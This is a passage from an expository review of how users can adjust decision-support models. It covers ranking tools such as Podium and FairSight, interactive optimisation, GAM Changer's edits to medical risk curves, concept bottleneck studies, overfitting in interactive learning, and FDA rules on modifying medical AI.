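Wall and colleagues see such conflicts as a chance for reflection. In their example, a football fan drags a favourite team to the top and may find that the tool needs a negative weight on points scored. She may then decide that the team isn't very good. She may be right, but the small case above shows that a strange weight can also come from too few examples, and that a broken ranking can come from a low penalty or from a preference that no weighted sum can capture.

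Four experts in information visualization tried Podium by ranking films. All of them found it useful to rank whole films instead of setting weights, and one discovered that she preferred newer films. When the results surprised them, two looked for an explanation in the data, while another doubted the model. A participant whose rejected film kept returning to the top described this as "having an argument with the model". Two participants gave lower ranks to films they had not seen. Podium would treat these ranks as judgments of the films' attributes, although they only reflected what the participants had watched. With four participants and no comparison group, the session can reveal problems like these but cannot measure how well the inferred weights match people's preferences. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2022) object in *RankAxis* that weights derived with Podium or WeightLifter do not guarantee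 a ranking that satisfies the user.

Users can correct Podium by ranking more rows, clicking an arrow to push one attribute's weight up or down in the next round of fitting, or dragging the weight itself. In Wall and colleagues' football example, clicking the arrow for rushing average once and confirming one more team raises that attribute's weight from −1% to 7%. Users cannot replace the weighted sum, and the ranking uses only numerical attributes.

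### Choosing the algorithm and its fairness settings

*FairSight* (Ahn and Lin, 2019) lets people change more than the weights. It ranks individuals, such as loan applicants, so that an organisation can pick the top k. The user can choose which features the model may use, which algorithm produces the ranking, which group to protect from discrimination and how many people to select. Most of these changes require the tool to refit a model.

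FairSight divides the process of ranking people into three phases and lets the user intervene in each. In the data phase, it shows how strongly each feature is associated with membership of the protected group, and the user can drop a feature. In the model phase, it checks whether people with similar features get similar ranks, and the user can switch to an algorithm designed for fairness. In the outcome phase, it measures how the protected group and everyone else fare at the top of the ranking, and how many of the top-ranked people are actually qualified. The user can then have the tool reorder the ranking so that it draws from both groups with a set probability.

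Ahn and Lin demonstrate this with a fictional credit analyst and 250 real records from a German credit dataset, half of which are for women. They calculate their main fairness score by counting the qualified women in the top k, giving more weight to higher ranks, and dividing by the same weighted count for men. A score of 1 means parity.

The analyst starts with nine features, a standard statistical model (logistic regression) and the top 45 applicants. The score is 0.3, heavily in favour of men. She removes the applicant's sex, but then notices that marital status reveals it, because nearly all the men in the data are single and most of the women are married or divorced. Removing marital status brings the score to 0.53. She next removes the status of the applicant's current account, which raises the score to about 0.6. Finally, she switches to an algorithm meant to remove the effect of group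 membership on the predictions, and the score rises to 1.26. Extending the list from 45 to 50 people improves a second fairness measure by 0.14, while the share of qualified people stays at 0.82.

Several of these steps mix facts with priorities. Account status may well help predict who repays, so dropping it gives up information for the sake of fairness. The final score of 1.26 favours women by about as much as 0.79 would favour men. Ahn and Lin call this outcome fairer, and it is much closer to parity, which is 1, than before, but someone still has to decide whether to stop there. They acknowledge having no generally accepted way to trade fairness against the quality of a ranking.

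In a user study of FairSight, 20 participants, most of them graduate students who knew machine learning, used both FairSight and Google's What-If Tool, which lets people probe a model's performance and fairness. On the nine questions that both tools could answer, accuracy was 95% with FairSight and 80% with the What-If Tool, and participants rated FairSight as significantly easier to understand and more useful. However, the questions followed FairSight's own framework, and an answer counted as correct if the participant pointed to the relevant information on the screen. The study therefore shows that people could find information in FairSight, but it didn't test whether they would select fairer or better lists of applicants.

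Participants spent 80% of their time finding and removing biased features, and much less on the algorithms. This may be because people who know about lending can understand a feature such as marital status, while choosing between two fairness algorithms requires technical knowledge. FairSight also limits users to two groups at a time, one protected and one not. It can accept new algorithms, but somebody has to program them first.

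### Moving along the best trade-offs

ValueCharts, WeightLifter, Podium and FairSight rank options from an existing list. Many planning problems have no such list. A delivery company with a dozen vans has too many possible routes to write down, so it uses an optimisation solver, a program that searches for the best solution to a mathematical model of the problem. The model consists of decision variables (which van visits which customer, and when), constraints (each customer's delivery times) and an objective, such as the shortest total distance. In interactive optimisation, a person can change the model or steer the search while the solver works.

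When several objectives conflict, there is a set of best trade-offs rather than a single best solution. In this set, known as the Pareto front, no objective can improve without another getting worse. One form of interactive optimisation lets people move along the front and see how much they give up with each step.

Radiotherapy shows how this works. A treatment plan has to deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing the organs around it. Suppose that two plans treat a prostate tumour equally well. Plan A gives the bladder an average dose of 20 units and the rectum 30, and plan B does the reverse (the numbers are invented). Radiation doses add up in proportion to the strength of the beams, so the software can mix the two plans by mixing their beam strengths. A doctor who wants to protect the rectum moves its slider from 30 down to 24. The software combines 40% of plan A with 60% of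 plan B, and the bladder's dose rises from 20 to 26. She sees the result at once, because the slow calculations took place before she touched the slider. (Solving the whole problem again for that exact compromise might produce a slightly better plan than the mixture.)

The clinician decides whether giving the rectum six fewer units of dose is worth giving the bladder six more, which is a question about the patient. She doesn't have to assign the rectum a weight, such as 0.6, and guess what doses it would lead to.

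By moving along the front, a planner can also see compromises that would not rank first under any weights. If the planner's halfway project had slightly worse values, 0.74 for congestion relief and 0.48 for low environmental harm, it would still be among the best trade-offs, since the highway is worse for the environment and public transport is worse for congestion. But for any positive weights, it would score below the average of those two projects' scores, so one of them would always rank above it.

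*Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop* (Liu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) discusses this kind of tool more generally. Its account of how people work with a solver came from an earlier, small qualitative study in which health professionals tried an interactive system for planning prostate cancer treatment with brachytherapy (radiotherapy from sources placed inside the body). The participants came to trust the system by using it.

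For their test, the researchers built a tool for planning delivery routes. Users can change the constraints and the objective, or edit a route by hand and see the effect on the total distance. They can also lock the parts of a solution they like while the solver improves the rest, and save several solutions in a gallery to compare side by side. Changing the objective alters a priority, while editing a route overrides one output. Locking a route is between the two because it adds a temporary constraint to the current problem.

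Ten people used the tool to solve various routing problems. They found it highly usable, and their comments and behaviour generally supported the design. The study did not set out to measure whether their routes were better than the solver's own, but Liu and colleagues mention an earlier system for a similar problem whose developers reported that human guidance improved the solutions.

Two controlled experiments examined people's trust in a solver. When people received feedback about the solver's progress, they trusted it too much. When they could manipulate the solutions themselves, their trust matched the solver's quality more closely. This second finding may not apply to people who change weights or objectives, because the participants were changing outputs.

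Even in a highly interactive system, the solver limits what people can ask for. A linear solver, for example, accepts only constraints in which quantities add up in fixed proportions. A dispatcher can set a limit of 200 km a day for each van, but can't specify that each extra hour at the wheel tires a driver more than the last, unless a specialist can rewrite that rule in a form the solver accepts.

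## How can a decision-maker correct a learned predictor?

A doctor's view of how strongly a symptom counts towards a patient's risk can be factually wrong, unlike the city planner's priority weights. But she may also know better than the model, because the records leave out things she knows about her patients. Depending on the tool, she can apply this knowledge by editing the learned parameters, correcting an intermediate step in one prediction, or giving feedback that retunes the model.

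### Redrawing one curve

Most learned models are hard to edit because each parameter affects the prediction only in combination with many others. A generalised additive model (GAM) gives every input its own term:

g(prediction) = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

If x₁ is the patient's age, f₁ is a function, learned from data, that gives each age's contribution to the total. A doctor can read it as a curve plotted on a screen. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as death from pneumonia, the total is in log-odds, and g(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) converts a probability p to that scale. Some GAMs also have terms for pairs of inputs.

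Suppose the constant is −2.0, a patient's age adds 0.4, his blood pressure adds 0.5 and his asthma subtracts 0.3 (the numbers are invented). The total is −1.4, which is a predicted risk of about 20%. If a doctor sets the contribution of asthma to zero, the total becomes −1.1 and the predicted risk 25%. The other curves don't change. Her edit also raises the predicted risk of every later patient with asthma, though by different amounts. For a patient with asthma whose total was −3.8, it goes from 2.2% to 2.9%.

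*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for making such edits on screen. The user selects a stretch of a curve and drags it up or down, levels it, replaces it with a straight line or sets it to zero. She can also require the stretch to only rise or only fall, and the tool then finds the shape that meets this requirement while departing least from what the model had learned. After each edit, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy for everyone in a sample of cases, for the people the edit affects, or for a group such as women. It also shows which characteristics are unusually common among the affected people. It saves every edit with a note, so that users can return to an earlier version.

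The asthma example comes from a real model, trained on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It predicted that asthma lowers the risk of dying, probably because hospitals treated asthmatic patients earlier and more intensively. The prediction may be good for patients who will get the same care, but using it to decide who needs care is dangerous. A researcher on the team, working with a physician, therefore set the effect of asthma to zero. Wang and colleagues call this a conservative edit, since asthmatic patients may be at higher risk than others.

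Accuracy on the old records could not have justified the change, because the asthmatic patients in those records did survive more often. Nor could it have justified an edit to the age curve. The model's risk score dropped sharply after the age of 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. The physicians feared that very old patients would miss out on care, so the team levelled the curve. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the edit affected 28 people, disproportionately women, and produced two more false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004.

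Another physician on the team edited a model that predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data came from 26,564 young patients at a large hospital. The table lists some of the edits. The model uses breathing rate and blood pressure as differences from what is normal for the child's age.

| Input | What the model had learned | Edit | Reason |
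|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Risk peaks at about 96°F | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F | Nothing in physiology makes 96°F more dangerous than 95°F |
| Temperature | Risk dips at 103–104°F | Level the curve | Doctors may have delayed treatment to see whether medicine brought the fever down |
| Breathing rate | Risk falls when the rate is more than 21 below normal | Level the curve | No physiological explanation |
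| Breathing rate | Risk fluctuates when the rate is well above normal | Make the curve only rise from 7 to 40 above normal | Faster breathing should not mean a lower risk |
| Systolic blood pressure | Risk falls when the reading is more than 15 below normal | Hold the risk at a high level | A false alarm is safer than a missed case |

The physician smoothed the breathing curve but kept its plateau between 8 and 28 above normal, which a straight line would have erased. Children in that range often have asthma or bronchiolitis and are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis.

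The blood pressure edit differs from the others in the table because it reflects the physician's priority. Only 19 of 5,000 children had readings more than 20 below normal, and most of these readings were probably errors, but the physician still wanted the model to give these children a high risk. A lower decision threshold would have made the same caution explicit, whereas the edited curve includes it in what looks like an estimate of risk. If the hospital later lowers the threshold for the same reason, it will count the caution twice for these children.

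Wang and colleagues say they might edit a prostate cancer model in the opposite direction, because they consider false alarms the greater danger. But the doctor in Vickers and colleagues' biopsy example worried far more about missing a cancer. Two hospitals with these priorities could have different "facts" in their models.

Seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment also disagreed about whether to edit it. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little. Five thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway. One argued that other inputs already captured inexperience, and the other did not want people to be penalized for having no debt. Another two left the pattern in place, one of whom said that finance experts should decide. One participant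 worried that people could now add whatever relationship they liked to a model.

Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance there. The editing sessions show that physicians can find and change suspicious patterns within minutes, but they do not show whether the changes help patients.

### Correcting a step in one prediction

A curve is useful only if people understand the input, and nobody can redraw the effect of a single pixel in a photograph. A concept bottleneck model solves this by first predicting a few readable concepts from the photograph, such as whether a bird has a striped chest, and then predicting the species from those concepts alone.

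If the first part misses the stripes, a user can switch "striped chest" on, and the second part recalculates the answer. The parameters of both parts stay the same, so the model may miss the stripes again in the next photograph. The correction is like fixing a wrong input, except that the model produced the wrong value. If the second part is a weighted sum, each concept moves the score by a fixed amount, which may be too little to change the answer even for the current photograph. If all the concepts are right but the answer is wrong, the user can only override the answer or enter a concept value she knows is false.

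*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of these models with 705 people recruited online. In one, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 participants had to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items and never learned which answers were right. The model was right on eight of the ten, so anyone who always accepted its answer would have scored 80%.

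The researchers randomly assigned participants to four levels of support. The table shows the share of correct judgments.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who were shown concepts did significantly better than people without support. But being able to edit the concepts improved results by at most one percentage point over just seeing them, a difference well within the range of chance.

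In the email study, seeing the concepts made people less likely to follow the model's wrong answers. Participants who saw only the model's answer followed it 45% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 32% for those who also saw the concepts but could not edit them. In the sparrow study, participants who could edit the concepts still followed 40% of the wrong answers.

Participants were more likely to edit a concept when the model had got it wrong. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, where a concept such as time pressure is partly a matter of opinion, the figures were 22% and 9%. They left most of the errors unchanged, and more than a third of the people who could edit concepts never did.

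Bogani and colleagues conclude that the interactive part of these models helps people who use it, provided that the task is hard and the concepts are easy to identify. Their main evidence comes from the sparrow study, where excluding participants who never edited anything raises accuracy with editable concepts to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. But people who edit may simply be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email study, so carefulness is unlikely to explain everything. This is a fair point, but carefulness may help more with visible feathers than with the tone of an email. Random assignment supports only the comparison of all participants, in which the option to edit made almost no difference.

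The participants who edited concepts also rated the system's ability to outperform a novice lower than those who saw only its answers did. Correcting a model may draw attention to its mistakes.

### Feedback that retunes the model

In interactive machine learning, people correct a model repeatedly while it learns. *EXMOS* (2024) traces the term to work by Fails and colleagues, whose users trained a system to divide up images, looked at its mistakes and corrected them in the next round. The feedback can be a label, a correction to the data or advice about a feature. *LIMEADE* (2020) shows how to apply such advice even to an opaque model. The user comments on the features in an explanation, and the system turns the comments into artificial training examples. It then retrains the model on them.

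A stroke therapist in *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* (2020) wanted to include or exclude features and correct scores that seemed wrong. Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues then built a system that allows this, described in *A Human-AI Collaborative Approach for Clinical Decision Making on Rehabilitation Assessment* (2021). A motion sensor records a patient doing an exercise, such as raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. The system judges whether the range of motion is normal, whether the movement is smooth, and whether the patient compensates with other parts of the body, for example by lifting a shoulder.

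The system combines a neural network with a set of rules from therapists. Each rule divides a measurement by a threshold and caps the result at 1. The rules' overall score is the average of these results. A therapist can add a measurement, remove one or change its threshold for a particular patient. They can also take the threshold from the patient's healthy side.

Removing rules can change a patient's score considerably, as one of Lee and colleagues' examples shows. The patient's affected arm scored 0.30 for reaching the target, compared with 0.88 for the healthy arm. Two elbow measurements were 1.00 and 0.68 for the affected arm and 0.95 and 0.71 for the healthy one. With the healthy side as the threshold, the three rules give 0.34, 1 and 0.96, an average of 0.77. That is quite a high score for an arm that got barely a third of the way to the target. If the therapist removes the two elbow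 rules, the score falls to 0.34.

The final assessment is a weighted average of the network's score and the rules' score. The weights depend on how well each has matched a therapist's judgments, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops with both missed cases and false alarms. Feedback that improves the rules therefore also increases their weight, but it doesn't change the network's parameters. Based on the average figures Lee and colleagues report, the rules' weight would grow from about 42% to 48%.

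Five therapists each tuned the system for three patients. They made about nine changes per patient, most of which added a measurement. The rules' F1 score rose from 0.58 to 0.76, and the whole system's rose from 0.83 to 0.91.

The improvement is large, but it is an improvement in matching a single therapist's judgment. A second therapist's assessments matched the first's with an F1 of only 0.79, so the tuned system agreed with the first therapist more than a colleague did. This does not show that the system became more correct. The interface also showed the therapists how much a change would improve the system's performance, and Lee and colleagues describe no separate recordings for testing the tuned rules, so some of the gain may be specific to the recordings that the therapists worked on. The study also did not test whether therapists judged patients better with the tuned system. In a separate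 experiment, they agreed with one another more when they could see the system's analysis than when they had only the videos (an F1 of 0.71 against 0.66), but nobody tuned the system in that experiment.

### When the user and the data disagree

Designers of decision-support tools must decide how far a user's feedback can outweigh the data. *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?* (Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2019) studies this choice in topic models, which sort documents into themes by finding words that tend to occur together. These models don't recommend decisions, but they make the conflict between feedback and data easy to see.

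In one example, a model of newspaper articles has a topic with words such as "court", "law" and "justice". A user wants to add "injustice", which ranks 1,035th in that topic. Kumar and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. "Constraints" push the word's occurrences in the articles towards the law topic, but there are so few occurrences that "injustice" rises only to 631st place. "Informed priors" change the model's starting assumptions, which is much like adding imaginary occurrences of the word. With enough of these, "injustice" rises to first place.

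Kumar and colleagues measured control as the change a user got divided by the change she asked for. When she asked for a rise of 1,034 places to first place, the constraints produced a rise of 404, or 0.39 of the request, and the priors produced the full rise. They also simulated users who made sensible or random changes to models of 7,000 articles. When a simulated user created a new topic out of random words, the method with constraints put only 8% of those words into it, while the two methods with priors put in at least 98%, applying random changes as fully as sensible ones. For most types of change, the constraints produced more coherent topics, though the average differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

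Injustice has a lot to do with law, as the user in the example assumes, but these articles rarely use the word. If the topic is meant to describe the articles, ranking the word 631st is better than ranking it first. If she wants a category for finding articles about injustice, the system should rank the word where she wants it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that control may be undesirable when a user's wishes conflict with reality, and that future systems need some way to tell the user about the conflict.

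But the data can also mislead. A system that always followed the records would have kept the asthma effect, because the records supported it. The physician had good reason to overrule them, based on knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatic patients, which the model's inputs did not include.

### When corrections fail to carry over

People are less likely to improve a model when the data already contain what they know. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people with machine-learning experience to improve a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Each participant saw 56 words, one at a time, and decided whether the model should use each one. The screen showed examples of the word in reviews and the model's F1 score with and without it, calculated on 100 reviews. Whenever a participant rejected a word, the system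 retrained the model without it.

On those 100 reviews, the average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 other reviews not used for feedback, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. Anyone watching the screen would have thought the model was improving. A gain of 0.04 on 100 reviews corresponds to only about four reviews, and some words will help with that many by luck. Fitting a model to such coincidences is called overfitting.

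The fall on the other reviews was too small to be statistically significant, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that the participants' work did harm. It does show that the work did not help, even though participants said they had relied much more on their own sense of the words than on the scores.

Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations with different data, learning methods and ways of choosing words. Overall, the changes made no reliable difference. They improved models built from 500 texts and worsened those built from 5,000. On average, they also worsened models of tweets and of spam email, and slightly improved models of film reviews. A model built from 500 texts can benefit from being told that "awful" is negative, but one built from 5,000 has probably learned that already. More pneumonia records from the same hospitals, by contrast, would only have strengthened the false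 lesson about asthma.

The type of model affects which predictions an edit can harm. Removing a word and retraining can change the prediction for any review, including reviews that don't contain the word. Editing one stretch of a GAM's curve changes the predicted risk only for people whose values fall within that stretch.

Wu and colleagues suggest that tools could show the state of the whole model before inviting changes, treat a correction as uncertain evidence instead of a command, and have people check the training data and the model's errors instead of tuning small parts of it. GAM Changer does some of this by reporting how an edit affects different groups. But in both hospital examples, the 5,000 cases used to measure these effects came from the training data, so they could not reveal overfitting as Wu and colleagues' 2,500 unseen reviews did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their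 safeguards cannot rule out overfitting, harmful bias or deliberate manipulation.

Later research has also moved towards correcting the data. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) gave 74 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers a model that predicts diabetes. Its training records had obvious faults, including many zeros. Half the participants could choose which variables to use and set upper and lower limits for them, while the other half could only accept or decline automatic corrections. After ten minutes, 84% of the first group had improved their model's accuracy, compared with 67% of the second. The first group clicked more but did not retrain the model significantly more often, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how their trust changed.

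Healthcare workers are well placed to recognise an impossible measurement, so this task is more promising than judging words one by one. However, participants could retrain the model repeatedly and were trying to maximise its accuracy, which is also how Wu and colleagues' participants ended up with a gain that did not carry over. The result is strong evidence of better models only if accuracy was measured on patients whose data played no part in this process.

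### Scope, speed and reversibility

| Correction | Predictions it can change | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw part of a GAM's curve | All later cases with values in that part | At once | Restore an earlier version |
| Correct a concept | The current case | At once | Switch the concept back |
| Change a patient's rules in the stroke system | That patient's assessments | After recalculating the score, without retraining the network | Restore the old rule or threshold |
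| Move a word in a topic model | Potentially any document | After a short round of refitting | Restore a saved model; the opposite request may not lead back to it |
| Remove a word or training records | Potentially any later case | After retraining | Restore a saved model, or put the data back and retrain |

A narrow correction has to be repeated whenever the model makes the same mistake. If a concept bottleneck model regularly misses stripes on birds photographed in shadow, users will have to switch on the stripes concept each time, and the experiment by Bogani and colleagues suggests that they often won't. Changing the learned parameters could fix the error for everyone, but a mistaken change would also affect everyone, including patients whose doctors had no part in making it.

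Retraining a model after putting deleted data back may not reproduce the old model exactly, because many training procedures involve randomness, so restoring the old model exactly may require a saved copy. If a hospital had been using a badly edited model, staff would also need to know which version produced each recommendation so they could find the affected patients and review their cases.

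## Why do most tools stop at inspection?

Managers were setting the parameters of computer models more than fifty years ago. John Little, an operations researcher at MIT, built marketing models for large companies. In *Models and Managers*, Little (1970) argued that a manager probably won't use a model that is hard to understand, gives absurd answers or leaves out important things. He said a model should also be "easy to control" and "adaptive", and he called a model that met all these requirements a "decision calculus". He used "easy to control" to mean only that the user knows which inputs would produce a desired output, which is close to what-if analysis. He used "adaptive" to mean that people could change the model itself as they learned more.

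In practice the inputs often included parameters. Little (2004) recalls in *Comments on “Models and Managers”* that good data were scarce in the 1960s. A manager's judgment could therefore supply a number that nobody had measured, such as how strongly sales respond to advertising. The evidence on whether this helped was mixed. Two field experiments and one laboratory experiment reported better decisions with models that included such judgments. In two further sets of laboratory experiments, by Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin, participants who used a model with parameters set by judgment made worse decisions on average.

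Some early programs even let users build the model. *R&D Analyst* (Regan and Holtzman, 1992) describes a commercial program that helped managers decide whether to fund a research project. The user started from a diagram with five nodes: technical achievement, investment, contribution (what the project brings in if it succeeds), net present value and the funding decision. She could split technical achievement into tasks, say whether the project needed all of them to succeed or only one, and later change or delete parts of the model.

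In an invented example, a project has two tasks with independent 80% and 50% chances of success. The project succeeds 40% of the time if it needs both tasks and 90% of the time if either is enough. If success returns $10 million and the project costs $5 million, this one change to the model turns an expected loss of $1 million into an expected gain of $4 million. The program did limit its users in some ways. For example, it would not accept an investment estimate until they had finished the technical part, because the cost depends on the tasks.

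In the late 1970s, companies began to collect large amounts of data from automated transactions, such as barcode scans at supermarket checkouts. By the mid-1980s, the data and computing power available for marketing consumer goods had grown about a thousandfold. According to Little, interest in setting parameters by judgment faded as data became available. Data companies built models of price and promotion effects into their processing, and managers, who called the resulting figures "data", tended not to realise that they came from a model.

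So learned models probably replaced editable ones in marketing, although this is one participant's account. The explanation doesn't extend to every decision. Scanner data can replace a manager's guess about prices because supermarkets sell the same cereal every week, but each research project is different, so past records could not have replaced all the judgments in R&D Analyst. A city planner can't use sales records to work out how much a wood is worth, either. Scanner data removed the main reason for asking the manager, but a parameter fitted to data can still be edited, as GAM Changer's curves show.

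### Research that set out to display models

Much of the research on learned models aimed to show how the models work rather than to give users control over them. Oral and colleagues cite two surveys of visualization for explainable AI, which found that designers concentrate on displaying a model's inner workings rather than on how end users could use the model in their decisions. This aim explains research prototypes better than commercial products. It also doesn't rule out user control, since a designer who displays a parameter can usually add a control for it.

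Most tools may stop at inspection because their designers thought an explanation was enough. Marshall Fisher, who built scheduling and inventory models, told Little that most of his failures came from giving sophisticated black-box models to managers, who would not act on recommendations they didn't understand. An explanation can overcome that resistance without simplifying the model. It helps much less when a manager understands the recommendation but thinks the model is wrong.

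The people who might have asked for control often joined the project late. Oral and colleagues found that designers usually involved decision-makers only after building a first prototype, or in the final evaluation, and that few studies asked participants to make decisions. The reviewers struggled to extract the alternatives, criteria and preferences from most of the papers. A designer who does not know that a planner weighs traffic against woodland has no reason to build a control for that trade-off.

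The late involvement of decision-makers is documented, but its effect on control is an inference, because Oral and colleagues did not compare tools that involved them early with tools that involved them late. The stroke system fits the explanation, because a therapist wanted to choose the features and Lee and colleagues then built a system that allowed it. But consulting decision-makers earlier would not always produce an adjustable model. In a study that Oral and colleagues cite, decision-makers from companies, government and other organizations complained about limited interactivity and asked for more ways to enter data and arrange it on the screen.

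Leaving controls out can also be a good choice. Oral and colleagues accept that some decisions need simplicity and speed more than extra features. But the papers often lack any discussion of this trade-off, so it is hard to tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

### Parameters with no meaning of their own

A large neural network has millions of parameters or more, so nobody could use a slider for each one. Even a single slider would be hard to use. For example, a small piece of a network might multiply its input by 2, replace any negative result with zero, and multiply the rest by 3. Changing the 2 to 6 and the 3 to 1 would give the same output for every input. The 2 has no meaning by itself, so a doctor cannot judge whether it is too high.

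Opacity makes it hard to edit a neural network's raw parameters by hand, but it doesn't prevent users from moving a decision threshold, choosing between two trained networks or giving feedback for retraining. It also can't explain why most of the tools in Oral and colleagues' review have fixed formulas, since a weighted sum isn't opaque and only five of the 27 tools use AI or machine learning to help with the choice.

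### What an edit does to a risk estimate

Even when users can understand a parameter, there may be a good reason to lock it. Suppose that a model estimates the risk of an illness from two measurements, a and b:

log-odds = −2 + 0.8a + 0.5b

For a patient with a = 2 and b = 1, the total is −2 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 0.1, which corresponds to an estimated risk of 52%. If the model is well calibrated, about 52 of every 100 patients with this estimate have the illness. If a doctor then raises b's coefficient from 0.5 to 1, the total rises to 0.6 and the estimate to 65%, although nothing about the patient has changed.

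| Patient | Original estimate | Estimate after doubling b's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| a = 3, b = 0 | 60% | 60% |
| a = 2, b = 1 | 52% | 65% |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 18% | 27% |

If the original estimates were right, two of the new ones are wrong. The ranking has also changed, so a hospital that treats the highest-risk patients first would now start with the wrong one.

The decision threshold does not have this problem. By the formula from decision curve analysis, written here in terms of costs, acting is right when

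risk ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The patient with a risk of 18% falls just below it, so the tool recommends no treatment. A doctor who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm can lower the threshold to 10%, and the tool will recommend treating the patient. The estimate stays at 18%, which is what the patient should hear if he asks how likely he is to be ill.

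Doubling b's coefficient would also get him treated, but it would change the priorities in a way the doctor probably didn't intend. For patients with b = 1, the edit adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which has the same effect on their recommendations as keeping the old estimates and treating a miss as 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm instead of four times. For patients with b = 2, it is the same as treating a miss as 10.9 times as bad.

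Editing a model's coefficients also makes earlier test results out of date. If a user changes only the threshold, the developer can count the misses and false alarms from stored estimates for a group of test patients, without running the model again. A new coefficient changes the estimates, so the developer has to repeat the test. If users can set each of ten coefficients to one of three values, there are 59,049 possible models, and probably nobody has tested the one a user chooses.

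Software can do some of this testing automatically, as GAM Changer does, and this works well if the hospital has suitable test data. But if users keep editing until the score improves, the data no longer provide a fair test. Wu and colleagues' participants had this overfitting problem.

These calculations justify caution about coefficients and leave thresholds open. It is only an inference that designers lock their models for this reason.

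### Rules for changing medical software

In the United States, many medical AI tools need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid repeated applications by setting out future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the tool.

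The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that these recommendations are not binding. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

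The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, which the current version replaced, gives a hypothetical example of software that recommends ventilator settings. Under its plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model for patients with a particular condition to improve performance at particular hospitals. If the retrained model passes the tests in the plan, the manufacturer can install it at those hospitals without a new application. But the manufacturer needs a new application if it has to use a different reference standard from the one in the plan, even though the plan covers the retraining.

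A plan like this can adapt a model to local patients, but the manufacturer makes the change, so a doctor who disagreed with a coefficient could not use the plan to alter it.

The FDA does not forbid all adjustment by users. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists alert thresholds, and even model parameters, among the things that users might configure. Under the draft, manufacturers should describe who makes these choices, any training those people need, and whether a setting applies to one patient, a clinic or a whole hospital network. Users should be able to tell which setting is active. If a device has several operating points, such as preset thresholds, the labelling should describe its performance at each, including for subgroups of patients.

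In April 2026 the FDA still planned to finalise its guidance on managing AI over a product's lifetime, according to MedTech Dive. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

The FDA's documented rules for approved software restrict untested changes to the model but allow tested settings. The rules may still discourage manufacturers from offering control, because each extra setting has to be tested and described, but this is an inference. They also don't explain why tools for city planners or investors have locked models.

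### Secrecy, upkeep and time

Secrecy is a poor explanation for tools that stop at inspection, since a company that wanted to keep its formula from competitors would hide the weights instead of displaying them. The FDA's 2024 guidance excludes trade secrets, where appropriate, from labelling and public summaries, but this doesn't show that secrecy is the reason users lack control.

Locking a simple model doesn't keep it secret if users can enter any case and see the exact risk. In the model with two measurements, a = 0 and b = 0 gives a risk of 11.9%, which is a log-odds of −2. Raising a to 1 gives 23.1%, or −1.2. Raising b to 1 instead gives 18.2%, or −1.5. The differences from −2 are the model's weights, 0.8 and 0.5, so a user can work out the whole model from three cases. A company worried about copying therefore has more reason to restrict what-if analysis or round its scores than to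 lock the threshold, since a movable threshold reveals nothing that exact scores don't.

Maintenance is a more plausible reason, though it too is mostly inferred. If 50 hospitals edit the same model, the company may have to support 50 versions and check every update against each of them. The questions for manufacturers in the 2024 guidance suggest what this involves: whether an update will go to all devices or only to certain patients or hospitals, how users will see which version they are using, and whether there is a plan for returning to an earlier one. Saved weights and thresholds are much easier to maintain because they are only a few numbers. After an update, though, the company would still need to check that the model finds about as many cases at the old threshold as it did before.

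Some writers have commented directly on users' time. Fisher thought that managers did best with simple, transparent models, but that after a while they might tire of the "care and feeding" these need. Once they understood more precisely what they wanted, the decision could sometimes be automated. According to Regan and Holtzman, consultants usually built each decision model from scratch with a group of experts, which was worth the effort only for large decisions. R&D Analyst reduced that effort by reusing the same basic structure for many projects.

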